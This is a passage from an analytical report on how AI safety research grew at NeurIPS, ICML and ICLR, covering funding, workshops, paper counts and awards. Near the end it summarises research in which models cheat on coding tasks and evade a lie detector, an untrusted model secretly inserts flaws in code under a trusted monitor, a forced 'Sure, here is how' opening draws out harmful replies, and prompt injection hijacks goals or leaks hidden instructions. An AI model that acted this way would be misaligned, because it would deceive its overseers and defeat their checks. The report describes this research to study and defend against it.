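| Geiger's research group | September 2024 | $737,000 | Two years of interpretability research, course materials and mentoring |
| ICML | June 2025 | $12,545 | Workshop on technical AI governance |

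The first grant probably paid for some of the 2022 prizes, but it is unclear which. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) mentions prizes for "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022, which could mean the workshop's $100,000 in paper prizes, the separate $50,000 contest to detect Trojans, or both. Together they would make up only about a tenth of the grant, most of which was presumably for philosophers. The workshop met online, so its organizers could offer large prizes without also paying for travel and food.

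The grant to Geiger's group came two months after Geiger helped run the first interpretability workshop. According to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* (2024), none of it was for workshops. But it supported course materials and mentoring, which produce people who later submit papers, so it may have helped the next workshops more than a larger prize fund would have.

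Only the smallest of the four grants went to a conference. Good Ventures' record, *International Conference on Machine Learning*, describes a workshop to encourage discussion between machine learning researchers and policy experts. It was to be held with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers. Open Philanthropy chose the grant through an open request for proposals on the responsible governance of AI.

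On Manifund, Nanda explained a small contribution to the CVPR workshop by saying that workshops at leading conferences are a good way for people to make contacts and for junior researchers to meet senior ones. Nanda added that the workshop would happen without the money, which was for extras such as dinners for speakers, organizers and "other notable people". Rott Shaham agreed that a dinner was important.

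Companies also pay for workshops, though usually on subjects closer to their products. SambaNova, which makes AI chips and software, advertised that it had sponsored workshops at NeurIPS 2023, including one on training language models to follow instructions. AI companies' clearest contribution to the safety workshops has been their employees' time. A few days of a senior Google DeepMind researcher's time could easily be worth more than the $1,750 in prizes at the 2024 interpretability workshop.

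### Meeting outside the sessions

Nanda's preference for paying for dinners reflects a common view that people learn the most at conferences outside the talks. Safety researchers have organized many informal gatherings. On 28 November 2022, the day NeurIPS began in New Orleans, a group met near the convention center for an unconference, a meeting whose participants supply most of the program. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* invited attendees to lead half-hour discussions or give ten-minute talks, and left plenty of time for one-on-one conversations. The organizers gave the exact location only to registrants.

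The ML safety socials took place at the conferences and had no papers or reviewers. After a social at NeurIPS 2022, the hosts ran others at ICML and NeurIPS in 2023. In the abstract for ICLR's *ML Safety Social* in 2024, Mantas Mazeika and David Krueger reported more than 150 people in the room at once at ICML and more than 200 at NeurIPS. These figures come from hosts promoting their next event, but they suggest a social could draw as many people as a well-attended workshop.

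A social is also much easier to organize than a workshop. NeurIPS asks for a one-paragraph description and at least two organizers from different institutions, and its social chairs offer to help people find a co-organizer. Someone who can't get a workshop accepted can still bring people together at the conference.

Anyone with an ICML workshop registration could attend the talks at the 2024 interpretability workshop, but the evening party required an invitation, for which people could apply. Newcomers who weren't invited could miss the conversations where people arranged their next projects.

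### The Alignment Workshops

The largest private meetings are the Alignment Workshops, which are not part of any conference. The first took place in San Francisco in February 2023. According to *Alignment Workshop talks*, a post that accompanied the recordings, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and NYU organized it for 80 machine learning researchers. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI opened it with a talk on the possibility of artificial general intelligence, and Steinhardt gave another main talk. FAR AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and runs events, now hosts the series.

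| Dates | Place | Conference in the same city |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | None |
| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | ICML |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz | None |
| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS |
| 2–3 March 2026 | London | None |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | ICML |

Five of the eight meetings took place just before a major conference or as it began, when many of the people FAR AI wanted were coming to the city anyway. Researchers who want to attend or speak fill in an expression-of-interest form, according to FAR AI's *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*. Outside reviewers do not have to approve the series' subject or speakers, as they do for a conference workshop.

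The New Orleans meeting had 149 participants, a keynote by Bengio, 12 longer presentations and 25 short talks, according to FAR AI's *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024). More than 500 guests came to the evening party. Open Philanthropy's grant for the meeting was about $1,100 per participant and 13 times as large as its grant for ICML's governance workshop. Much of the difference is probably the cost of hiring a venue and feeding people for two days, which workshop organizers at ICML don't have to do on the same scale.

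The private meetings and the conference workshops share many speakers. Nanda, Carlini and David Bau all spoke at FAR AI's *Vienna Alignment Workshop*. Bau also spoke at the interpretability workshop in the same city a few days later, and had been on SoLaR's 2023 panel. Bowman, one of SoLaR's organizers, spoke in San Diego in 2025 as a research lead at Anthropic. The workshop teams barely overlapped, but their members could meet regularly at these events.

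### Did outside money set the agenda?

Open Philanthropy had helped fund Hendrycks's doctorate, and it also funded the nonprofit that Hendrycks directed. In 2022, Hendrycks ran a workshop that offered prizes for discussing existential risk. Hendrycks had argued in the Alignment Newsletter that safety had to be discussed beyond effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on it. Open Philanthropy likewise said that its fellowship for doctoral students was partly meant to build a community. Its 2022 fellows included Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI.

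Such a network can influence a field without buying a place on any program. A team with travel money can confirm better-known speakers, which makes its proposal stronger. People who meet at a private event can also agree on a topic for the next workshop. Ben Bucknall spoke on open problems in technical AI governance at the Vienna meeting in July 2024. A year later, ICML hosted its first workshop on that subject, with money from Open Philanthropy. Researchers were also writing about the subject elsewhere, so the talk may have had no influence on the workshop.

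The opposing view is that these people did necessary work that others were not doing. Workshop slots at NeurIPS were fairly easy to get in 2022, yet only one workshop there was mainly about AI safety. Many experienced organizers, including those who ran workshops on trustworthy machine learning, could have organized another but chose other subjects. Without Hendrycks and the rest of that small team, NeurIPS would quite possibly have had no safety workshop that year.

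This defense is much weaker for 2026, when NeurIPS rejected 352 valid workshop proposals. Safety organizers now take places that other capable volunteers want, and some of those volunteers would probably run safety workshops themselves.

Money also seems to explain little of the later growth. The first interpretability workshop offered only small prizes, yet submissions to the series grew more than fivefold. Philanthropy may have contributed earlier by paying for researchers' training and the work they later submitted, but that is a different kind of influence from choosing a workshop's topics.

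The concern about a few people setting the agenda applies more to the Alignment Workshops. One organization, FAR AI, chooses the participants and speakers, and a single funder covered at least part of the cost of one meeting. One reason to keep such meetings small is that researchers from competing companies may speak more freely among people they know. But a student whom FAR AI turns away can't submit a paper instead, as they could at a conference workshop.

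FAccT's rules on money appear stricter than those of NeurIPS or ICML, judging by the latter two conferences' workshop pages. In FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, the organizers promise to name every funder and disclose what funders receive in return. Sponsors can give only to a general fund and may not specify how the conference spends their money. Under that rule, no sponsor could have paid specifically for a prize on existential risk, and a small workshop might have trouble paying for a speaker's flight. Requiring workshop organizers to publish their donors and the amounts given would take them almost no work and would let readers judge the donors' influence.

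## How much safety research do the main conferences now accept?

Roughly one in 100 papers accepted by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2022 was about AI safety. By 2026 it was one in 12, and most of those papers had no visible link to the organizations and funders that specialize in safety. These figures come from a study that sorted papers by their content, not by the area authors chose on the submission form. Other definitions of safety put its share of ICLR 2026 papers anywhere from 4 to 18 percent.

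### How a language model sorted 55,794 papers

In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety courses, collected every paper that ICLR and ICML had accepted since 2019, and every NeurIPS paper from 2019 to 2025. The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts.

| Class | A paper that would fit |
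|---|---|
| AI safety, meaning misalignment and risks from the most advanced models | Detecting when a model deceives its supervisors |
| Truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI | Reducing the number of false citations in a chatbot's answers |
| Ethics and fairness | Testing whether a hiring program favors men |
| General capabilities | Generating images faster |

This definition of safety is narrower than the one most workshop organizers used. For example, it would probably exclude most of the papers on fairness, privacy and reliability at the Safe Generative AI workshop.

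The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and rated how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. The team adjusted the model's instructions until the results fitted the team's own criteria. It published those instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can look up any decision, but the write-up doesn't include an error rate.

Interpretability is the largest of the 17 subdomains and probably the hardest to draw a boundary around. The team counted interpretability as safety, and it includes work such as tracing a circuit inside a language model. A method that shows a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis is explainable AI, which belongs in the second class. A method for explaining a language model's answers could count as either.

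### Growth in number and in share

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of accepted safety papers rose 111-fold from 2019 to 2026. Part of the rise came from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS. The rest came from a 25-fold increase in safety's share of accepted papers. At the 2019 share, ICLR and ICML would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

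These multiples are sensitive to small changes in the 2019 count, which was only nine papers. If the model had found five more, the 111-fold rise would have been 71-fold. A 2022 baseline is more reliable. Since then, safety papers have increased about 21-fold and all papers 2.4-fold, so the share of safety papers has risen almost ninefold.

The share of safety papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Since then it has risen by about two percentage points a year. Leaving out NeurIPS probably doesn't distort the 2026 share much, because the team found similar shares at all three conferences, but it does lower the number of safety papers counted. At the same share, NeurIPS 2026 would add about 83 safety papers for every 1,000 in its proceedings.

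### Did the research change, or only the abstracts?

A classifier that looks for something rare can produce many false alarms. If DeepSeek had wrongly labeled 1 percent of the non-safety papers as safety, about 110 of the 999 papers it labeled as safety in 2026 would have been false alarms.

But a constant error rate can't explain the growth. The model labeled only 0.3 percent of the 2019 papers as safety. Even if all of those labels were wrong, the same error rate would account for only about 40 of the 999 papers labeled as safety in 2026.

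A rising error rate could explain more of the increase. Far more papers are now about language models, and many of their abstracts mention harmful outputs or human preferences, which makes them easier to mistake for safety papers. Authors may also have learned to present ordinary work as safety work, much as workshop organizers adopted the word "trustworthy". The model had no access to the rest of each paper, so it could not detect whether the experiments matched the abstract.

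Wording seems unlikely to account for most of a ninefold increase. Specialists could test this by reading a random sample of full papers from 2022 and 2026, without knowing the model's labels, and comparing the model's error rates in the two years.

### Which safety problems the papers are about

| Subdomain | Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models compute their outputs | 657 | 28.2% |
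| Alignment training | Training models on human preferences or rules | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs designed to cause errors | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against misuse | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
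| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities such as hacking | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watching models for harmful behavior | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems that interact | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Theory of how ideal agents reason and act | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules for AI and ways to enforce them | 26 | 1.1% |
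| Control | Limiting the harm a model could do if it worked against its users | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting AI progress and planning for it | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately given a flaw for study | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | Misuse of AI to cause biological harm | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests of their own | 2 | 0.1% |

Interpretability and alignment training make up nearly half of the total. Another third covers attacks on models and defenses against them (adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards). Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. At first, there was almost no work on dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, or scheming and deception.

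Over eight years, the conferences accepted 48 papers on scheming and deception, control, and model organisms, the subjects closest to a system working against its supervisors. That is about one in 1,160 of all accepted papers. One workshop, Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, accepted 14 papers in 2026 on misaligned goals, deception or evading oversight, a somewhat wider category.

The figure of 48 is probably too low, because the model used to classify the papers could assign each one only one subdomain. A paper that examines a model's internal activity to detect lying, for example, could count as interpretability, monitoring, or scheming and deception. Much of the work on these newer subjects also appears outside the proceedings, in preprints, company reports, blog posts and workshops, which the team did not count.

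Most of the 8.3 percent of papers counted as safety research are about understanding, training or attacking current models, rather than specifically about keeping control of advanced AI. Some of this work will help with control, but a count can't measure how much. The team wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this badly and that people sometimes disagreed about it.

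### Who writes the papers

The team also searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. The list also included AI companies that do safety research, such as Google DeepMind. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, a note of thanks or only a passing mention.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to one of these organizations or funders. In 2026, 150 of 954 were, or 16 percent. Those 954 exclude 45 papers that had changed titles and that the team could not retrieve. The number of linked papers rose 30-fold, while the number without a link rose from four to 804.

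The linked share fell too much for missing data to explain the drop. The team estimates that it overlooked about 10 percent of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 percent. If all 45 missing papers also had a link, the figure would be about 21 percent. The 2019 share is based on only nine papers, but the later years also show a fall. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link. If the team counted links the same way throughout, about a third of the papers before 2026 had one.

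The ranking of organizations depends on how credit is assigned. MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. When a paper counts for every author's organization, the companies are ahead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. The count of papers led favors MATS and Mila because the team credited training programs even if they appeared only in the acknowledgments, and credited nonprofit institutes more readily than companies.

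Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, the largest safety funder, in 120 papers, or about one safety paper in 20. The next two funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appeared in ten and eight papers. Acknowledgments understate Open Philanthropy's influence, since a researcher whose doctorate it funded may not mention that years later, but it did not pay for most of this research directly.

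The team concluded that, since most of the growth now comes from outsiders, funders should try to improve the quality and relevance of safety research instead of only adding researchers. That is sensible if the outsiders' papers are less useful, but the team did not establish that they are. The seven-point scores could help test this. If papers without a link score much lower on average, part of the growth is in work that only touches on safety.

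### Why other counts disagree

*What ICLR 2026 Is Really About*, a PIRA blog post, gives a figure more than twice as high. It sorts 5,410 ICLR posters by topic and finds signs of safety, alignment or jailbreaks in 953 of them, or 17.6 percent.

The main difference is that these topics overlap. A poster on a more efficient way to train chatbots on human preferences could count under efficiency, reinforcement learning and alignment at once. The classification study put each paper in only one class, so the same work could easily end up under general capabilities.

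The same blog post also gives a much lower figure. Of the 2,260 posters on language models, 225 dealt directly with safety, jailbreaks or red-teaming, which is 10.0 percent of the language-model posters and 4.2 percent of all posters at the conference. Among the language-model posters, 503 were about alignment and preference training, and 415 were about interpretability. The three groups together make up between 9 and 21 percent of all posters, depending on how much they overlap.

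The classification study covers all three subjects as well as adversarial robustness, but its figure is only 8.3 percent. Its classifier must therefore have excluded many papers on preference training or interpretability that PIRA included.

| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRA, broad | ICLR 2026 posters | Any sign of safety, alignment or jailbreaks | 17.6% |
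| Classification study | ICLR and ICML 2026 | Safety as the paper's main class | 8.3% |
| PIRA, narrow | ICLR 2026 posters | Language-model posters directly about safety, jailbreaks or red-teaming | 4.2% |
| Classification study | Three conferences, 2019–2023 | Safety as the paper's main class | 0.9% |

Even a broad definition of safety research produces a small share when the total includes enough other research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology research, used a deliberately wide definition that included security. It counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research published in English. The classification study's share for 2019 to 2023 is about half that.

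The classification study is the best of these sources for the trend because it applied one rule to every year. About 8 percent is a reasonable estimate for 2026 if safety includes interpretability and work on adversarial inputs. Removing those two subdomains would cut the number of safety papers across all years by 41 percent. The figures for the subdomains on deceptive or uncontrollable systems are more useful for a reader who cares mainly about those risks, and they are far below 1 percent of all papers.

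### Awards and oral presentations

Prizes indicate what senior researchers think is important better than paper counts do, because a small committee compares the best papers from the whole conference. Committees have honored safety-related work every year since 2023.

In 2023, NeurIPS made *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, a runner-up for its outstanding paper award. Developers had usually trained one model to predict which answers people prefer, then used its scores to train another. The paper showed a simpler method, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Like much of the research on alignment training, the method helps align models, but developers also use it just to make chatbots more pleasant or better at mathematics.

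The 2024 case is more clearly about safety. According to MATS, some of its researchers contributed to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues that won a best-paper award at ICML. People who judged debates between language models answered 88 percent of reading-comprehension questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for people who saw no arguments. By contrast, a paper accepted by the ML safety workshop two years earlier had found that debate did not help people with questions of this kind.

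The same conference chose *AI Control*, by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, for an oral presentation. The paper tests ways to get useful code from a strong model that might secretly insert flaws, with a weaker but trusted model checking its work. Only nine papers in the classification study are about control, so a subject can gain attention at a conference well before many people publish on it.

In 2025, ICLR gave an outstanding paper award to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's reply. If an attacker forces the reply to begin with words like "Sure, here is how", the model often continues with harmful instructions. Training models to recover from such an opening made them harder to attack.

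*The Obfuscation Atlas* received one of the five honorable mentions at ICML 2026 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, 2026). Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues trained language models on coding tasks where cheating was possible, and penalized them whenever a lie detector that read their internal activity gave a warning. Some models kept cheating openly. Others changed their internal activity so that the detector missed the deception, or changed what they wrote so that it no longer set off a warning. Combining a strong penalty for warnings with a limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point reduced these failures. The committee thought the results useful for overseeing models but found the paper's language of honesty and deception somewhat anthropomorphic.

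One of the seven papers that ICML honored in 2026 was on safety. That is about what chance would produce, since seven accepted papers drawn at random would include at least one on safety slightly less than half the time. The program chairs also aimed for variety by taking candidates from all eight top-level subject areas. One of those chairs, Sharon Li, had been a panelist at the 2022 ML safety workshop.

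Other awards went to papers on subjects related to safety. One of the six outstanding papers listed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) is about measuring uncertainty in high-stakes predictions. Of the two outstanding papers and one honorable mention in ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026), the closest to safety is a study in which language models did 39 percent worse on average when users gave instructions over several turns instead of all at once. Both papers would probably count as work on reliability in the classification study.

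ICLR also chose 224 papers for oral presentations in 2026, about one in 24 of those it accepted. If safety papers were chosen at the same rate, about 19 of them would be orals. Counting the actual number would be a much better test of their standing than a few prizes.

### Tutorials and invited talks

Tutorials are lectures that teach a subject, so they show what organizers think the rest of the field should know. *What's on the programme at #ICML2025?* (Smith, 2025) lists twelve tutorials for ICML 2025, including three on safety subjects: alignment methods for language models, mechanistic interpretability, and jailbreaking. ICML later canceled the alignment tutorial, leaving two safety tutorials out of eleven.

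NeurIPS's *Tutorials* lists 14 tutorials for December 2025, including one on alignment and another on mechanistic interpretability and older ways of explaining models. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) covered human values, training methods, oversight and extreme risks in two and a half hours. Yoshua Bengio gave the last part, a safety argument for a design called Scientist AI. Existential risk, which had been the special subject of one online workshop three years earlier, was now part of a general introduction for anyone at the conference.

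Safety had fewer tutorials at ICML in 2026. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Tutorials*, Vernade and White (2026) explain that they asked the community for ideas and condensed the 118 they received into six topics, one of which combined safety with unlearning, watermarking and fingerprinting. They chose seven tutorials from 52 proposals, in addition to three by people they had already invited. Only one, on unlearning data at scale, clearly fits the safety topic. An invited tutorial has "alignment" in its title, but it is mainly about calibration, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. With so few places, a drop from three planned tutorials to one is weak evidence of a trend.

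Invited talks on safety are rarer still. Anca Dragan, known for research on getting robots and other AI systems to do what people want, was one of five invited speakers at ICML 2025. NeurIPS (2026) has announced 13 speakers across three cities for its 2026 meeting. Its summary of their subjects includes reinforcement learning, science, mathematics and the ethical, social and environmental impact of AI, but doesn't mention safety or alignment by name.

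### Position papers

In a position paper, researchers argue for a view about the field and need not report a new method or experiment. ICML opened a separate track for such papers in 2024, and NeurIPS has since added its own. The tracks suit safety research because many of its disputes are about which risks matter and what researchers should do about them. One of ICML's first position papers, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.

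The most prominent example so far is a criticism of alignment research, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, which was ICML's outstanding position paper for 2026. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that the methods for stopping a model from producing harmful text would work equally well for a government that wanted to stop it from discussing a massacre or an opposition party. The two track chairs ranked the nominated papers separately and arrived at nearly the same order. Agarwal and colleagues report that the paper's real-world evidence and proposals for limiting such misuse impressed the chairs.

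The honorable mention went to a paper on deepfakes by Li Qiwei and colleagues. They argue that technical research on fake media neglects people depicted in sexual images without their consent.

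## Did the workshops move safety research into the main tracks?

The workshops probably brought few papers into the main tracks that would not have got there anyway. Four of the five prize papers from the 2024 interpretability workshop reached a main track, but three of those four were already under review there before the workshop's deadline. Safety's share of main-track papers also grew fastest just after a year in which NeurIPS and ICML had hosted almost no safety workshops. The workshops may still have changed what some people chose to study, but that is harder to detect, and the most detailed estimate relies on guesses for quantities that would need to be measured.

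### What would count as an effect?

If a workshop moved safety research into the main tracks, some of its authors would submit main-track papers that they would otherwise have abandoned or never begun. Newcomers would keep writing about safety after their first workshop paper. Over several years, workshop participants would also become main-track reviewers and area chairs, so safety papers would get better-informed reviews.

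All of this can happen without the workshop causing it. A paper's quality tends to help it both at a workshop and in a main track. Sharon Li went from the 2022 workshop's panel to chairing ICML's 2026 program, but Li was already well known by 2022, which is presumably why the organizers invited Li.

Crediting a workshop with an effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Even a good comparison can mislead if another cause would have been enough to produce the same effect. Aaron Mueller's prize-winning 2024 paper is about a version of this problem inside neural networks. The blog post *Review on causality for mechanistic interpretability in ICML 2024* illustrates it with two people who throw balls at a wine glass. If either ball would have broken the glass, taking one away changes nothing, and an observer may wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. Similarly, ChatGPT and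 a good workshop could each have been enough to interest the same student in safety.

### What happened to seven prize papers

The 2022 ML safety workshop accepted more than 100 papers and gave ten of them best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, an essay by AE Studio, a software company that won one of the awards. The University of Oxford announced another of the ten awards. The table shows what later happened to these two papers and to all five prize papers from the 2024 interpretability workshop.

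| Paper | Workshop | Main track | Under review there before the workshop's deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts | 2024, first prize | ICLR 2025 | No |
| InversionView | 2024, second prize | NeurIPS 2024 | Yes |
| Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis | 2024, third prize | NeurIPS 2024 | Yes |
| Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning | 2024, honorable mention | NeurIPS 2024 | Yes |
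| Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects | 2024, honorable mention | None known | |
| Ignore Previous Prompt | 2022, best paper | None known | |
| All's Well That Ends Well | 2022, best paper | None known | |

The researchers submitted the full versions of the three NeurIPS papers before anyone at the workshop saw the work. The NeurIPS deadline for full papers was 22 May 2024, a week before the workshop's deadline of 29 May, as listed by ICML.

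Only the first-prize paper could have moved from workshop to main track in the way organizers hope for. The workshop met in Vienna on 27 July, about two months before ICLR's deadline, so Kiho Park and colleagues had time to use what they heard there. ICLR then chose the paper for an oral presentation. But the group hardly needed a workshop to get into a main track, because ICML had accepted an earlier paper by three of them, on the geometry of language models, for the main track of the same July conference. NeurIPS might also have rejected the prize paper in the meantime, but outsiders can't check this.

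Four out of five is much higher than the main tracks' usual acceptance rate of one in four. Most of the difference is probably because the workshop's organizers had picked these five as the best of 93 papers. A fairer test would follow all 93 and the 50 that the workshop rejected, and compare papers with review scores just above and below the cutoff.

The 2022 results look worse, but two winners out of ten are too few to support a conclusion about that workshop. Another of its papers, the study of how GPT-2 small fills in names, appeared in ICLR's main track in 2023. The dates were much like those of 2024, with ICLR's deadline on 28 September 2022, two days before the workshop's. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's five authors, was also an organizer of the workshop.

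### InversionView

InversionView is a method for working out what information a part of a network stores. Xinting Huang and colleagues submitted their paper on it to NeurIPS by 22 May and released a preprint a few days later. The workshop's organizers sent authors their decisions on 23 June. NeurIPS reviewers had been working on the paper for weeks when Saarland University announced the second prize on 21 August. NeurIPS accepted the paper in late September.

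The workshop could have helped in small ways. Huang and colleagues received comments from workshop reviewers before they had to respond to the NeurIPS reviewers, and a specialist in Vienna might have suggested an example for the final version. A NeurIPS reviewer who recognized the paper might also have known about the prize. But the paper was already a main-track paper, so the workshop would not have turned it into one.

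For such a paper, the workshop was mainly a place to find readers. This helps the authors and may lead other people to build on the method, but any count of papers that moved from one program to the other would miss these benefits.

### Ignore Previous Prompt

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), the AE Studio paper by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, took nearly the opposite path. It is about applications that companies build by giving a language model hidden instructions and then adding whatever the user types. The model receives both as text and may not keep them apart. Perez and Ribeiro tested two attacks on GPT-3: goal hijacking, in which a user's text makes the model drop its task and print something the attacker wants, and prompt leaking, in which the text makes the model reveal the hidden instructions. They found that even an attacker with little skill could do both, and they released a program,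 PromptInject, so that others could repeat the tests.

The paper appeared online on 17 November 2022, less than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its preprint record still lists the ML safety workshop as its only venue. Its subject, now usually called prompt injection, nevertheless became a standard topic in language-model security research. It matters more for agents, because they read web pages and emails written by strangers.

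This paper would be a failure in a count of workshop papers that reached the main tracks, although the main tracks did publish work on its subject. The workshop deserves some credit for giving an award to work on a neglected problem from a company with no reputation in academic research. But many people were bound to discover the problem for themselves once millions were using chatbots. On the day of the workshop, *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* reported that hundreds of Twitter users had already got around ChatGPT's safeguards.

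AE Studio is also a good example of a newcomer that stayed. After the award, the company wrote in an essay that its mission now included paying close attention to existential risk from misaligned AI. Two years later, its researchers gave the only contributed talk on misaligned goals at the Safe Generative AI workshop. The award may have encouraged the company to stay, but the essay opens with people asking ChatGPT for answers, so the company's account doesn't separate the award's influence from ChatGPT's.

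### What the Center for AI Safety estimated

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned a cost-effectiveness analysis of its programs for professional researchers, including the 2022 workshop, the ML safety social and the competition to detect Trojans. Dan Hendrycks gave the analysts high-level guidance early on and later did a few checks.

Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is roughly a year's work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. For each participant, the model computes

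QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>60</sup> *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *s* is the weight for the type of researcher and *a* is ability. The integral runs over 60 years. Inside it, *h* is time spent on research, *r* is the relevance of that research to safety, *p* is productivity, *d* is a discount for later work and *q* is the chance that the person is still in AI. The analysts calculated this with and without the program and counted the difference as the benefit.

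They illustrated the method with an imaginary program that costs $100,000 and has 100 participants, each of whom would otherwise do research with no relevance to safety. After the program, each participant's research has a relevance of 0.01 for 60 years. Without discounting, that is 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 in all, or 600 per $1 million. A tiny change in each person's research can produce this many QARYs per dollar because the program is cheap and careers are long.

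| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| ML safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The workshop with $75,000 less in prizes (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Trojan detection competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a talented scientist to study Trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a doctoral student to do so for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

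On these figures, the workshop was about 19 times as cost-effective as paying the scientist. Its prizes were less cost-effective than the rest of its budget. The last $75,000 of prize money produced 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. That is less than half the workshop's average, but still far more than the same money would produce if it paid the scientist.

These results depend on several assumptions. The analysts weighted a professor's hour at ten times a scientist's and 100 times a doctoral student's, which favors the workshop and the social over the Trojan competition, which attracted more engineers. They also discounted research by 20 percent for each year of delay, arguing that people who join a small field early have more influence on it. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about four and a half years of work today. The discount, together with adjustments for productivity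 and the chance of leaving the field, cut the workshop's estimated benefit from 5,200 QARYs to 360. But it cut the other programs' benefits by a similar factor, so it hardly affects their ranking.

The ranking depends much more on how far the workshop changed people's research, which nobody measured. The analysts asked people who knew the programs what participants worked on and how that might change, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They settled on a lasting increase in relevance of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. This is equivalent to a person moving 5 to 10 percent of their time from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness. If the true change were less than a twentieth of what they assumed, paying the scientist would have been the better choice.

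The analysts acknowledged this weakness. They calculated that switching between two plausible views of how relevant different subjects are could change the results by a factor of more than 1,000. They also recommended that future evaluations compare participants' research before and after a program with that of similar people who didn't take part. A reader who went through the code worked out that, in the model, a single social made attendees' research about 25 percent more relevant, and found this surprisingly high. A few hours of conversation can change the direction of someone's career, but it would be odd if it did so for a large share of attendees.

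The analysis also does not measure whether safety research moved into the main tracks, because a QARY counts the same whether the research appears at NeurIPS, in a blog post or inside a company. The program with the best score, the social, accepted no papers. So even by the model's estimates, much of the benefit comes from people meeting and very little from giving them somewhere to publish.

### The timing of the rise

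OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days before the ML safety workshop, and it had more than a million users within five days. Anyone who began working on safety in early 2023 could have been responding to either event, so no one can separate their effects by timing alone.

Safety's share of accepted papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The submission deadlines for the 2024 conferences fell in September 2023, February 2024 and May 2024. The nine safety workshops that NeurIPS and ICML hosted in 2024 took place in July or December, too late to have caused that year's rise. ICLR held its workshop on secure and trustworthy language models in May, but only days before NeurIPS papers were due.

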